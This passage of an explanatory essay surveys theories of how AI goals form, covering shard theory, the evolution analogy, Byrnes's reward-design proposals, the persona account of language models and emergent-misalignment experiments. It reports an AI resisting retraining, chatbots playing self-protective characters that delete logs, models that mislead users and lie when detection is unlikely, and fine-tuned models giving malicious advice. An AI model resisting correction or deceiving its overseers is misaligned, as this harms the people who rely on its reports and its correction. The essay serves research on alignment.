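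The theory also suggests that an AI could be safe without having good goals in every conceivable situation. Turner imagines a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this about himself, his kindness elsewhere can lead him to avoid the house. An AI might similarly avoid situations that would activate a harmful goal. But it would have to recognise them in advance, and people who want to misuse it will try to put it in those situations.

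Pope has a more ambitious hope, that training an AI by a process like the one that forms human values might reproduce parts of those values we wouldn't have known to specify. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, he compares aligning an AI with copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly than a second painter could, but the painter's copy also reproduces some of the texture and smell of the paint, even if nobody thought to ask for them. Pope thinks the two training processes are already similar, because brains learn mostly by predicting what they will sense, language models learn mostly by predicting text, and in both a smaller amount of learning from reward directs the result.

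Even if an AI learns in much the same way as a person, its rewards may be different. A child's friendships grow partly from an innate response to smiles, whereas a language model may be rewarded for passing software tests or pleasing human raters. Shard theory itself implies that similar learning from different rewards should produce different values. The comparison is therefore more useful for predicting how an AI's goals will form than for predicting whether they will be like human goals.

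Turner proposed a way to train an AI to want diamonds, partly to show how developers might instil a chosen goal. A critic replied that training focused on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. To make it intelligent, developers would have to train it on many other things, and shard theory implies that this would give it other goals. Developers would then need to know how the desire for diamonds would fare against those goals.

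### How evolution differs from training a network

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the evolution analogy fails because evolution works on two levels. Developers train a network by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the strengths of its connections to reduce its errors. Natural selection changes the genes that set up each new brain but never adjusts the connections in that brain, and what the brain learned is lost when the animal dies.

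Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, so one brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every generation of selection. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. On this account, human abilities rose suddenly because brains had always learned quickly and culture began passing some of that learning on to later generations. The figures are rough because there is no agreed way to compare one update in a brain with one generation of selection, though Pope thinks the brain's updates probably achieve more.

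AI developers have no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover, because they put most of their computing power into training one large network instead of training millions of small ones briefly and deleting them. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues that to repeat the human case by the same mechanism, developers would have to create an inner learner whose objective left out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the process that shaped it, and let it run without supervision.

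Pope also rejects contraception as an example of a trained agent going wrong in new surroundings. The maze agent learns with red doors and then meets blue ones without further training, whereas modern people learn from birth in a world with contraception. Pope therefore treats ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs. This is a good objection to the usual use of the example, but the example still illustrates a different risk. The innate reward for sex stayed much the same while the world changed, and it no longer leads as reliably to children. Developers who reuse an old reward function in a new environment could similarly find that it no longer produces the result they expected.

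### Whether the human case is evidence at all

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that evolution must provide some evidence. If civilisation had developed slowly over millions of years and people had consciously devoted themselves to spreading their genes, he argued, we would surely find that reassuring about AI. Since that did not happen, we should be at least a little worried.

Bayes' rule shows where the two disagree. Let $G$ be the claim that learning systems in general tend to undergo sharp left turns, and let $E$ be the human one. Then:

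$$\frac{P(G\mid E)}{P(\text{not } G\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid G)}{P(E\mid \text{not } G)}\times\frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)}$$

Pope thinks that evolution's two levels made the human turn, $E$, almost certain whether or not $G$ is true. Both probabilities in the middle fraction are then close to 1, so $E$ leaves the odds unchanged. Soares's argument works only if $P(E\mid \text{not } G)$ is small. Pope's view also makes him regard Mowshowitz's slow, gene-loving civilisation as nearly impossible. Mowshowitz found it easy to imagine, but he accepted that if the human turn was almost inevitable, people have no reason to cite it and should discuss the mechanisms directly.

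Pope accepts that AI progress could accelerate suddenly if AIs did AI research or sought out their own training data. Mowshowitz considers both highly analogous to the way people teach each other through culture, whereas Pope sees little similarity for research and a moderate amount for data. Mowshowitz is also unconvinced that the lifetime comparison is reassuring. If an agent's goals depend on the details of its training, developers who keep changing their data and methods can't assume that the next system will turn out like the last.

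Another critic doubts that we understand culture's role in the human rise. Animals had ways to pass on what they learned, including teaching and imitation, long before humans did. About a tenth of the cells in two areas of the monkey brain respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action, which the critic takes as evidence that a lot of copying was possible. So something other than a new way to pass knowledge between generations may have set off the human rise. Culture might have begun a second evolutionary search, in which ideas competed and spread much faster than genes.

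A commenter defended Pope by arguing that imitation conveys far less information than speech and doesn't let each generation improve on the last one's knowledge. This is plausible, and a count of brain cells doesn't show how much a monkey learns by watching. But Pope's argument assumes that we know why human abilities rose so suddenly, and several explanations remain open. That uncertainty weakens his claim that evolution is irrelevant, though it doesn't show that AI will follow the same course.

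### Did evolution succeed?

Cannell accepts the comparison with evolution but sees it as an example of successful alignment. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* measures success by the number of copies of a species' genes, and puts the human count at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. Cannell adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations that had died out this way. He also notes that people have used forms of contraception for thousands of years without dying out.

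Critics replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. A gene that helps its carriers reproduce slightly more than others but makes everyone reproduce slightly less will spread through the species even if the population shrinks. By this measure, people who could raise more children and choose not to are failing. Cannell answered that, by the same measure, a gene would be a triumph if it spread to every member of a species while reducing the population from a million to ten.

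Cannell is right that people have not driven themselves extinct by losing interest in reproduction. But the original argument was about what people want, and a large population doesn't show that they want to spread their genes. Hubinger and colleagues use the term pseudo-aligned for an agent that does well on its training objective while pursuing a different goal that happened to coincide with it. Such an agent can have an excellent record, but whether it keeps doing well depends on how much its surroundings change.

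### Evidence that would favour one precedent

The table sets both precedents beside the training of a network.

| | Evolution | One human lifetime | Training a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes that set up a learner | Connections in one brain | Connections in one network |
| What the process optimises | Relative reproductive success | Accurate prediction and innate reward | Accurate prediction, then rewards the developers define |
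| How often feedback comes | Once a generation | Perhaps twice a second, on Pope's estimate | At every training step |
| Who controls the data | Nobody | Parents, teachers and the learner, in part | Mostly the developers, though an acting AI produces some of its own |

In the first three rows of the table, training a network seems much more like a lifetime of learning than like evolution. In the last row, developers have more control than either precedent suggests. We can't determine from a table how closely an AI's goals will follow its training, but experiments could help.

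Researchers could test shard theory by training many copies of a network with the same reward function while varying what else is present when rewards arrive, and in what order. The theory predicts that the copies will acquire different goals because of their different training histories, and that each goal will be strongest in situations like those in which it formed. If all the copies ended up with the same goal and pursued it equally in every situation, that would be strong evidence against the theory. If their goals differed in ways that nobody could predict from their histories, developers would have less control than the lifetime comparison suggests, and the warning from evolution would deserve more weight.

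How much a system learns between the developers' updates also matters. Models that reason at length about hard problems don't seem to come as close to meeting Pope's three conditions as one commenter suggested, because developers can read the reasoning and train on its results. But an AI that kept its own notes for months and passed them to its successors would have something closer to human culture. Researchers could delete the notes to see how much ability it lost, and compare its goals before and after the notes accumulated. If most of its ability came from the notes and its goals had drifted as the notes accumulated, evolution would become a better precedent by Pope's own standard.

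## The brain's reward system as a design for safer AI

If networks acquire values much as people do, their values will depend heavily on what rewards them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, therefore studies the part of the brain that supplies human rewards. He expects that someone will eventually build a "brain-like AGI", an artificial general intelligence that learns and plans by the same methods as a human brain. He wants to know what reward function its programmers should write. Most people come to care about at least some other people, and if we knew which innate rewards lead to that, the programmers might be able to write similar ones.

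### Learning and steering

*Two subsystems* (Byrnes, revised January 2026), part of the online series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a steering subsystem, which does not. The learning subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its adjustable connections start out random, so its output is useless at first and gradually becomes useful with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that the genome lays out in advance.

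Some steering circuits produce behaviour directly. Mice apparently have a circuit that detects a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a diving bird, and connects directly to another circuit that makes them run. A mouse that had to learn this response might be killed before it did. Other steering circuits send training signals to the learning subsystem, and the most important of these is reward. Byrnes thinks differences in reward explain why squirrels and people learn such different things with broadly similar cortexes. To simplify, a squirrel's brainstem rewards it for burying nuts, and a human's rewards high social standing.

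The two subsystems also process sensory input separately. Signals from the eye go to the visual cortex, which learns, and to the superior colliculus in the brainstem, which has innate detectors. Byrnes argues that this duplication is necessary, though some writers regard it as clumsy design. Like Turner, he holds that no gene can specify where in the cortex a learned concept will form, so an innate reaction needs its own, cruder detector. By the same reasoning, the steering subsystem has no direct access to ideas such as debt or popularity.

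Byrnes thinks both subsystems are ancient, since the earliest vertebrates already had a precursor of the cortex. His division resembles the discredited theory that a primitive "lizard brain" sits underneath a modern one, but he rejects the evolutionary story behind that theory. He thinks flexible intelligence came from enlarging the learning subsystem. The telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with that subsystem, makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs.

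Byrnes claims that all motives, including the desire for justice, ultimately come from the steering subsystem. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) he points out that MuZero, a program that learns to play games, would act randomly forever if its reward were always zero. He also notes that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting, and others that control aggression. The MuZero example shows that a learner of this type needs some source of motivation, but not how specific the innate rewards have to be. A desire for justice might grow out of fairly simple ones.

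### From a newborn's reflex to a teenager's savings

Suppose an 18-year-old saves money every week to buy a car. No gene codes for cars or savings, so Byrnes has to explain how an innate reward could come to favour saving for one. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint of a theory he first published in 2024, proposes a mechanism.

A newborn's brainstem appears to direct attention towards faces and speech by reflex. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes that innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking feed a single signal in the steering subsystem, which indicates that another person is present or being thought about.

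The baby's brain then links this signal to something it has learned. As the baby gets to know her older sister, her cortex develops a pattern of activity that represents the sister. Circuits mainly in the striatum and amygdala, which Byrnes calls short-term predictors, learn which cortical patterns tend to accompany an innate signal. The sister's pattern usually occurs when her face is in view, so a predictor learns to respond to the pattern itself. After that, thinking about the sister can trigger the signal even when she is away. The genome supplies the signal and a way to learn what predicts it, so it doesn't need to specify where the sister's pattern will form.

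The child's own feelings then help her represent other people's. She feels sad when she loses a game, so her brain associates losing with sadness. When her sister loses, the same association links the sister with sadness, and an innate circuit responds by making the child feel bad. If the sister looks at her and smiles, the circuit makes her feel good.

By 18, a person has been rewarded with other people's approval thousands of times, and imagining approval gives her a weaker version of the same pleasure. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that someone saving for a car she will buy in three months is motivated by more than the car. Saving is pleasant immediately, because she feels proud of the plan and tells friends about it or imagines doing so.

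The mechanism depends on the predictors altering the reward itself. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) explains why with the example of a large spider. An innate detector can trigger alarm while the spider is in view, but it stops responding if you close your eyes. A learner penalised only by that detector would learn to close its eyes. In Byrnes's model, a predictor that responds to the sight of the spider also comes to respond when the learner believes the spider is nearby. This response produces a real penalty, so the learner keeps avoiding unseen spiders. Byrnes thinks concern for absent friends lasts for the same reason. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that empathy began when people failed to separate another's imagined pain from their own. On Byrnes's account, learning would correct that confusion unless the reward function itself responded to the other person's pain.

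### Sympathy reward and approval reward

Byrnes proposes that one innate circuit produces four kinds of social reward. The kind depends on whether the brain currently treats the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person seems to be thinking about you.

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval reward: their good feelings about you feel good and their bad ones feel bad |
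| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation reward: upsetting them feels good |

Byrnes would leave the bottom row out of an AI if possible. Even sympathy reward has drawbacks. It motivates people to relieve suffering, but also to look away from it, or to decide that the sufferer is an enemy or doesn't matter. It can also favour making people happy against their will, for example by slipping an antidepressant into someone's drink. Byrnes thinks approval reward usually prevents this, because we want others to think well of how we treat them.

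*Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) traces many behaviours to approval reward, including helping people, seeking credit, avoiding blame, pursuing status and following norms. Approval from people we like or admire has the strongest effect, which is why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. Approval reward also leads people to flatter their superiors and hide mistakes, so anyone who wants to copy it to make an AI more honest also has to deal with the sycophancy it encourages.

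### Reward that depends on thoughts

Programmers usually reward an RL agent for what it visibly does or for what happens in the world. Byrnes calls such reward functions "behaviorist" in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*. Two exceptions are curiosity reward, which depends on what the agent finds new, and approval reward, which in Byrnes's theory responds to what a person is thinking.

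To see why this matters, consider an AI that its programmers penalise for lying. As *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) points out, a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Suppose a lie gains the AI 2 units of reward, the programmers catch it with probability $p$, and getting caught costs 10. Let $c$ be the cost of imagining how someone it admires would regard the lie. Then the expected reward for lying is

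$$2-10p-c.$$

With no such cost ($c=0$), lying pays whenever the risk of getting caught is below 20%, and a more capable AI will find more lies of that kind. If $c$ is 3, lying doesn't pay even when discovery is impossible. (The numbers are invented.)

Byrnes uses the same idea to explain why people follow norms in private. Someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may stay anxious even though they know it can't get out. Similarly, the thought of a friend's disapproval can hurt even if the friend will never find out. Pride is the pleasant counterpart. Byrnes guesses that some people think about how they might look to others 10,000 times a day and get a small reward each time, often without noticing.

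However, a reward that depends on thoughts gives the agent a reason to control its thoughts. *Social drives 2* lists several ways people escape the pain of disapproval, such as not thinking about the person concerned or deciding that their opinion is unimportant. An AI that could do this more thoroughly than people do might reduce $c$ to zero and then lie.

Approval reward may also explain why people want to want things. Someone might like both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers and find reading embarrassing, she will tend to see walking as what she really wants and reading as a bad habit. If her friends admired the well-read instead, she would probably think the reverse. According to Byrnes, thinking about oneself usually involves imagining how one looks to others, so when her friends admire walkers, the thought of being one itself brings some approval reward.

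An agent without such a reward has less reason for this kind of inner conflict. Like the theorem-proving AI that resisted retraining, it wants to keep its goals because it is more likely to achieve them if it does. People, however, are often content for their values to change, and Byrnes thinks this is because their friends would approve of the change.

### A diagnosis of the dispute about alignment

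Optimists about alignment often observe that people and language models can be kind and will accept correction. Pessimists reply that a powerful AI will pursue its goals ruthlessly. *6 reasons* argues that much of this dispute comes down to whether future AI will have anything like approval reward. Byrnes considers three kinds of AI:

- Language models learn by imitating people, who have approval reward, so they show some of its typical effects. Researchers disagree about whether these effects would survive in more powerful models, and Byrnes takes no side.
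- RL agents will lack approval reward unless programmers write it into their reward functions, and nobody yet knows how.
- Ideal utility maximisers, as theorists usually describe them, have no place for it at all.

Byrnes expects RL agents and is therefore pessimistic. His diagnosis explains why each side finds the other's examples irrelevant. A human who welcomes new values has little bearing on an agent whose reward never responds to its own thoughts, nor does a proof about utility maximisers have much bearing on a system with different motives. But the diagnosis probably overstates the role of approval reward. Thornley's agents with incomplete preferences, for instance, could also accept shutdown without wanting anyone's approval. Someone could agree with Byrnes about what future reward functions will contain and still disagree with him about how dangerous the resulting agents would be.

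### Designing a reward function

*Two subsystems* sorts the possible contents of an AI's steering subsystem into those that intelligence requires, others that humans have, and those that humans lack. Curiosity probably belongs to the first group, along with some tendency to attend to people and language, at least early in training. Byrnes puts the social drives in the second group, citing high-functioning sociopaths, who can learn science, carry out elaborate plans and correctly say what is honourable without being moved by it. If he is right, an AI could become highly intelligent without acquiring a reason to care about people.

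The third group contains whatever rewards programmers invent, such as one for increasing a company's bank balance. Byrnes expects programmers to choose rewards like this because such rewards are easy to write and work well at first. The bank-balance reward would fail once the AI could hack the bank. He therefore thinks a brain-like AI would by default have motives quite unlike ours.

*We need a field of Reward Function Design* says that few people work on designing reward functions. A 300-page textbook on RL may give a few paragraphs to choosing the reward function and the rest to maximising it. Neuroscientists who work on AI similarly concentrate on the cortex and neglect the hypothalamus. A companion piece, *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025), treats human social instincts as apparent proof that some reward functions produce agents that aren't ruthless. This is encouraging, but the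 proof covers only beings with human bodies and abilities who grow up among people as powerful as themselves.

In *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, Adam Marblestone, who has worked on both neuroscience and AI, makes a broader case for studying how the brain trains itself. In 2016 he proposed that evolution had probably built many specialised cost functions, measures of failure that train different parts of the cortex to learn what an animal needs for its way of life. He now draws on Byrnes's two subsystems to explain where such signals might come from. On this view, engineers who copied only the cortex's learning rule would miss much of what makes animals learn useful things.

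Marblestone also contributed to *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues. Most of its proposals have little to do with motivation. They include copying how the senses represent the world, simulating brains and bodies in detail, training AI on recordings of brain activity, and using neuroscientists' methods to interpret networks. The proposal closest to Byrnes's project is to infer the brain's loss functions, the quantities that its learning reduces.

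Researchers cannot identify an animal's reward function from its behaviour alone, because many reward functions would lead to the same behaviour. They would also need to know how the steering circuits are wired. Since the roadmap appeared, Byrnes has developed his theory of the social circuits in more detail, but he says it still badly needs wiring maps and other experimental data.

### Byrnes's doubts about copying human drives

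In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) imagines that a team has built a powerful and ruthless brain-like AI and asks him how to fix it. He considers giving it sympathy reward and approval reward, and discusses three ways this might go wrong.

The AI might care about the wrong things. Human sympathy depends on rough innate cues such as faces and voices. These cues reliably trigger sympathy for relatives, but people disagree about whether flies deserve it. An AI might be as indifferent to us as we are to bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Programmers could train good detectors for human faces and speech, but they would still have to ensure that the AI kept caring about people as its understanding grew.

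Good conduct might also depend on a balance of power. Byrnes says that he is unusually careful about honesty, and that when he is tempted to lie he pictures himself getting caught. A superintelligent AI could devise lies that nobody could detect, and could win admiration by altering human brains. But he also notices that he worries about getting caught even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, yet hardly minds annoying people by openly disagreeing with them. This suggests that he cares more about being honest than about avoiding blame. He concludes that some virtues could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AI acquired them in the right way. One man's introspection is weak evidence for this, and nobody has ever held that kind of power over others.

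Byrnes's remaining worry is that an AI's desires about the future will crowd out its other desires. An AI with strong sympathy reward might want everyone to feel as much pleasure as possible, even if that meant strapping them down and drugging them. Approval reward would discourage this, but the AI might gradually shift society's norms until people approved. Byrnes replies that an AI with foresight could notice this drift and object to it. He adds that sympathy reward would do nothing near zero strength and overwhelm everything else at very high strength, so some strength in between should let both rewards influence the AI.

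However, a setting that suits a weak AI might not suit a strong one. Suppose an AI scores each plan by adding half the happiness it would produce to the approval it would bring. Helping people in the ways they ask produces 40 units of happiness and 10 of approval, for a score of 30. Drugging them produces 100 units of happiness and −50 of approval, for a score of 0. If the AI then invents a drug that produces 1,000 units of happiness, drugging people scores 450. Unless disapproval grows in proportion, developers would have to keep adjusting the balance as the AI became more powerful, and it might not let them.

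Byrnes's favourite plan, which he expects to fail, is to give an AI a strong dislike of confusion and hope that it comes to take pride in finding out the truth and sharing it. He compares this to a man who loves the taste of wine, comes to admire other enthusiasts, and ends up proud of being a connoisseur. Rewarding the AI with a particular person's approval seems riskier to him, because appearing honest is easier to learn than being honest. Under his plan, the AI would then advise people on how to protect the world from other dangerous AIs.

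Any such plan has to settle when to stop training the innate reactions, which is difficult. If developers keep updating them from examples labelled good and bad, the AI will eventually reach situations in which the labels no longer match what people meant. If developers stop, the AI's concepts will keep changing and the old reactions will become attached to the wrong things. A reader of *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, another part of Byrnes's series, made a related point about parents, whose love has to stay attached to a child whose appearance keeps changing. Keeping reactions attached to the right things would be much harder in a fast-learning AI than it is for the parents of a growing child.

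### How much of the theory is established?

Byrnes's account of approval reward fits a lot of everyday behaviour, but nobody has located the circuit. In the discussion below *Social drives 2*, he says that, as far as he knows, scientists have not yet found the groups of cells he expects to represent friends and enemies. He also accepts that several circuits might produce the effects he attributes to one. The theory is still changing. In June 2026 he added a note to *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an earlier essay on why people like and admire each other, saying that very little of it was still worth reading.

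The theory is flexible, which makes it hard to test by observing behaviour. It can explain a teenager following her classmates' norms by saying that she wants their approval. If she defies them, Byrnes suggests that she probably admires someone else, perhaps a character in a film. Either explanation may be true, but neither behaviour is strong evidence for the theory, because it can account for both. A better test would be to find the proposed cells in an animal, switch them off, and check whether the animal loses its social motives but keeps its appetite for food.

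One reader objected that a desire for approval could explain why people follow norms but not why they first began to punish those who broke them. Punishing would not have shown others what the punisher valued until it was common. Byrnes replied that people first became angry with those who made their lives worse. Anger then became a recognisable sign of what someone cared about, so people could win approval by displaying it. The reader found this plausible, although Byrnes had not worked out how the brain comes to treat a friend as an enemy.

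Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* explains norms differently from Byrnes. It describes a dedicated set of psychological mechanisms for learning norms, obeying them and punishing violations. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* is closer to his view, since it argues that approval and disapproval have acted as reward and punishment since early in human history. But approval could have this effect without the circuit he proposes. If people do have dedicated mechanisms for norms, an AI with only a copy of approval reward might want to be liked without coming to respect rules as humans do.

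Neuroscientists also disagree about how much structure the cortex has at birth. Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and the brain researcher Jeff Hawkins among his supporters. Most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, think evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex. Others compare the newborn cortex to a network that evolution has already trained. If either group of opponents is right, human social drives may rely on innate concepts that a randomly initialised AI would lack, so the same reward function could produce different values in the AI.

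The project's most practical assumption is that language models will not become AGI. Byrnes argued in January 2026 that they were far from being able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. He also says that a person can learn to drive with minimal instruction and a week of practice, whereas teaching an AI to drive took 15 years and $5 billion. Commenters replied that a learner driver has already spent years watching traffic and moving around, and that engineers designed roads for human eyes and habits. Language-model agents have also become much better at long tasks during 2026. They still don't build billion-dollar companies alone, but that is weaker evidence of their limits than it was in January.

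Reward function design could matter even if language models do become AGI. One commenter pointed out that developers increasingly train them by RL, with rewards that another model produces by interpreting written principles. The commenter added that few researchers have studied how different rewards would change the result. These rewards usually depend on what the model writes or does. A model rewarded for answers that seem honest has the same incentive as Byrnes's liar, who loses reward only when somebody notices the lie.

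## Human-like agency learned from human text

Byrnes hopes to give an AI human-like motives by copying the innate rewards behind them. Language models may acquire something like these motives, including the wish for approval, more directly by imitating people who already have them. Supporters of this view argue that a model cannot predict human writing well without modelling the goals and plans of the people in it. Later training then selects one of the many characters the model has learned to imitate. If this view is right, human psychology can help predict what a language model will do, even though the network works very differently from a brain and did not develop through a childhood.

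### From predicting words to playing a character

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next:

$$P(w_{n+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_n)$$

Here $w_1,\dots,w_n$ are the tokens so far. In pre-training, developers adjust the network to improve its predictions across a vast collection of books, articles, code and online conversations. A program writes text by repeatedly picking a next token according to the probabilities and adding it to the end.

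*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses a short story to show why predicting human text requires a model of people. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. When a version of Anthropic's Claude that had only learned to predict text continued the story, David wrote her a lukewarm reference. To assign that continuation a high probability, the network has to track what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

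At this stage the model has no character of its own and will continue a murderer's confession as readily as a saint's letter. Developers can get a rough assistant from it by formatting a prompt as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant" and including sample exchanges with helpful replies. The most likely continuation is then another helpful reply. In post-training, developers adjust the network further to produce more of the replies they prefer. Marks and colleagues think this mainly refines how the model represents the Assistant, including the Assistant's beliefs, goals and temperament.

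They also discuss a stricter idea, that each training example works like evidence about the Assistant. Suppose the model gives a 99% probability to the Assistant being a conscientious programmer and 1% to it being a malicious one. In response to a simple request, a conscientious programmer leaves a security hole 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. If a training example contains such a hole, Bayes' rule gives

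$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{hole})}{P(\text{conscientious}\mid\text{hole})}=\frac{0.5}{0.01}\times\frac{0.01}{0.99}\approx 0.5,$$

so the probability of a malicious Assistant rises to about 34%. A second example raises it to 96%. (The numbers are invented, and real training uses far more examples.) But if the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, both programmers would write it, and the example reveals almost nothing about character. This may explain a technique called inoculation prompting, in which developers keep the bad code in the training data but add a request for it. The resulting model doesn't become broadly malicious.

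### Is anyone playing the character?

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, gave an early account of chatbots as role players. Their main example is the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object settles on one. A chatbot may simply give answers that are consistent with each other. If you ask it to reveal the object, and then regenerate the reply, it may name a different object that fits the same answers. Similarly, the model doesn't commit to one character at the start of a conversation. It keeps open a range of characters that fit the text so far, and each exchange changes the range. (Shanahan and colleagues were mainly discussing models before post-training, and they note that a chatbot with private notes could write its object down.)

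According to Shanahan and colleagues, the system that generates the text has no goals, but the characters it generates can behave as though they do. Science fiction contains many AIs that attack people to protect themselves, so a suitable prompt can lead a chatbot to play one. A deleted server log is lost whether the chatbot that deleted it had a goal or was playing a character with one, and Shanahan and colleagues accept that this difference matters much less once a chatbot can send email or use other tools.

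Marks and colleagues are less sure that the characters are the only source of goals. The network might run the Assistant much as the laws of physics run the world, with no goals of its own. At the other extreme, it might have alien goals and play the Assistant only while doing so serves them. Between these extremes, training might produce a simple mechanism that switches characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice as a liar, or it could learn to play Bob whenever the Olympics come up, so that the system as a whole misleads users even though Bob is honest.

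One experiment suggests that post-training affects more than what a model writes as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. On heads, the Assistant would solve a problem about dice, and on tails, it would help to poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the version without post-training typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had evidently affected how the model wrote the user's message. This is evidence against the idea that a post-trained model only predicts text, but it could mean either that the network itself has preferences or that the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes.

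### Bad code and bad characters

If training selects characters, a small amount of bad behaviour in training should affect behaviour elsewhere. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code answered with insecure programs. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

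Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and found the same effect with bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. For each area they generated 6,000 questions and three sets of answers: correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong. They then asked each fine-tuned model 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

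Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with RL that rewarded wrong answers. Broad misalignment appeared again, even though a reward carries much less information than a written example. They took this as a sign that the training had drawn on something already in the network. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" or a similar character.

To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had become most active after the bad training and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. The most influential feature responded, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned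 versions behave better. Several other influential features responded to sarcasm, which fits the persona account, since a sarcastic character might give terrible advice as a joke.

Later work extends the result to other models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening single features. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

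The effects of the training vary too much to be described simply as replacing one character with another. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment was broad but varied from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted where it would appear. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention wanting control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. *A Case for Model Persona Research* uses a looser definition of a persona that fits these results better. It defines a persona as a set of traits that tend to occur together, and allows that some sets may be found only in AI.

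The change was also easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. This helps developers who notice the problem, but it also suggests that a model's character may not be very stable under further training.

### Predicting ten million choices

Centaur is a language model built to predict what people do in psychology experiments, as a test of how closely such a model can match real people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wrote out 160 experiments as text, with 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice by training a small set of added connections equal to 0.15% of the original network.

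They kept back a tenth of the participants for testing and scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood,

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Lower is better. The table compares Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists designed for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
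|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the fine-tuning data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None tested |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur can also generate its own choices. In a task that distinguishes model-based from model-free learning, some of its simulated participants planned, some relied on stored values, and others mixed the two, as people do. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, also reported that the model's internal activity predicted the brain activity of 94 people doing this task better than Llama's did.

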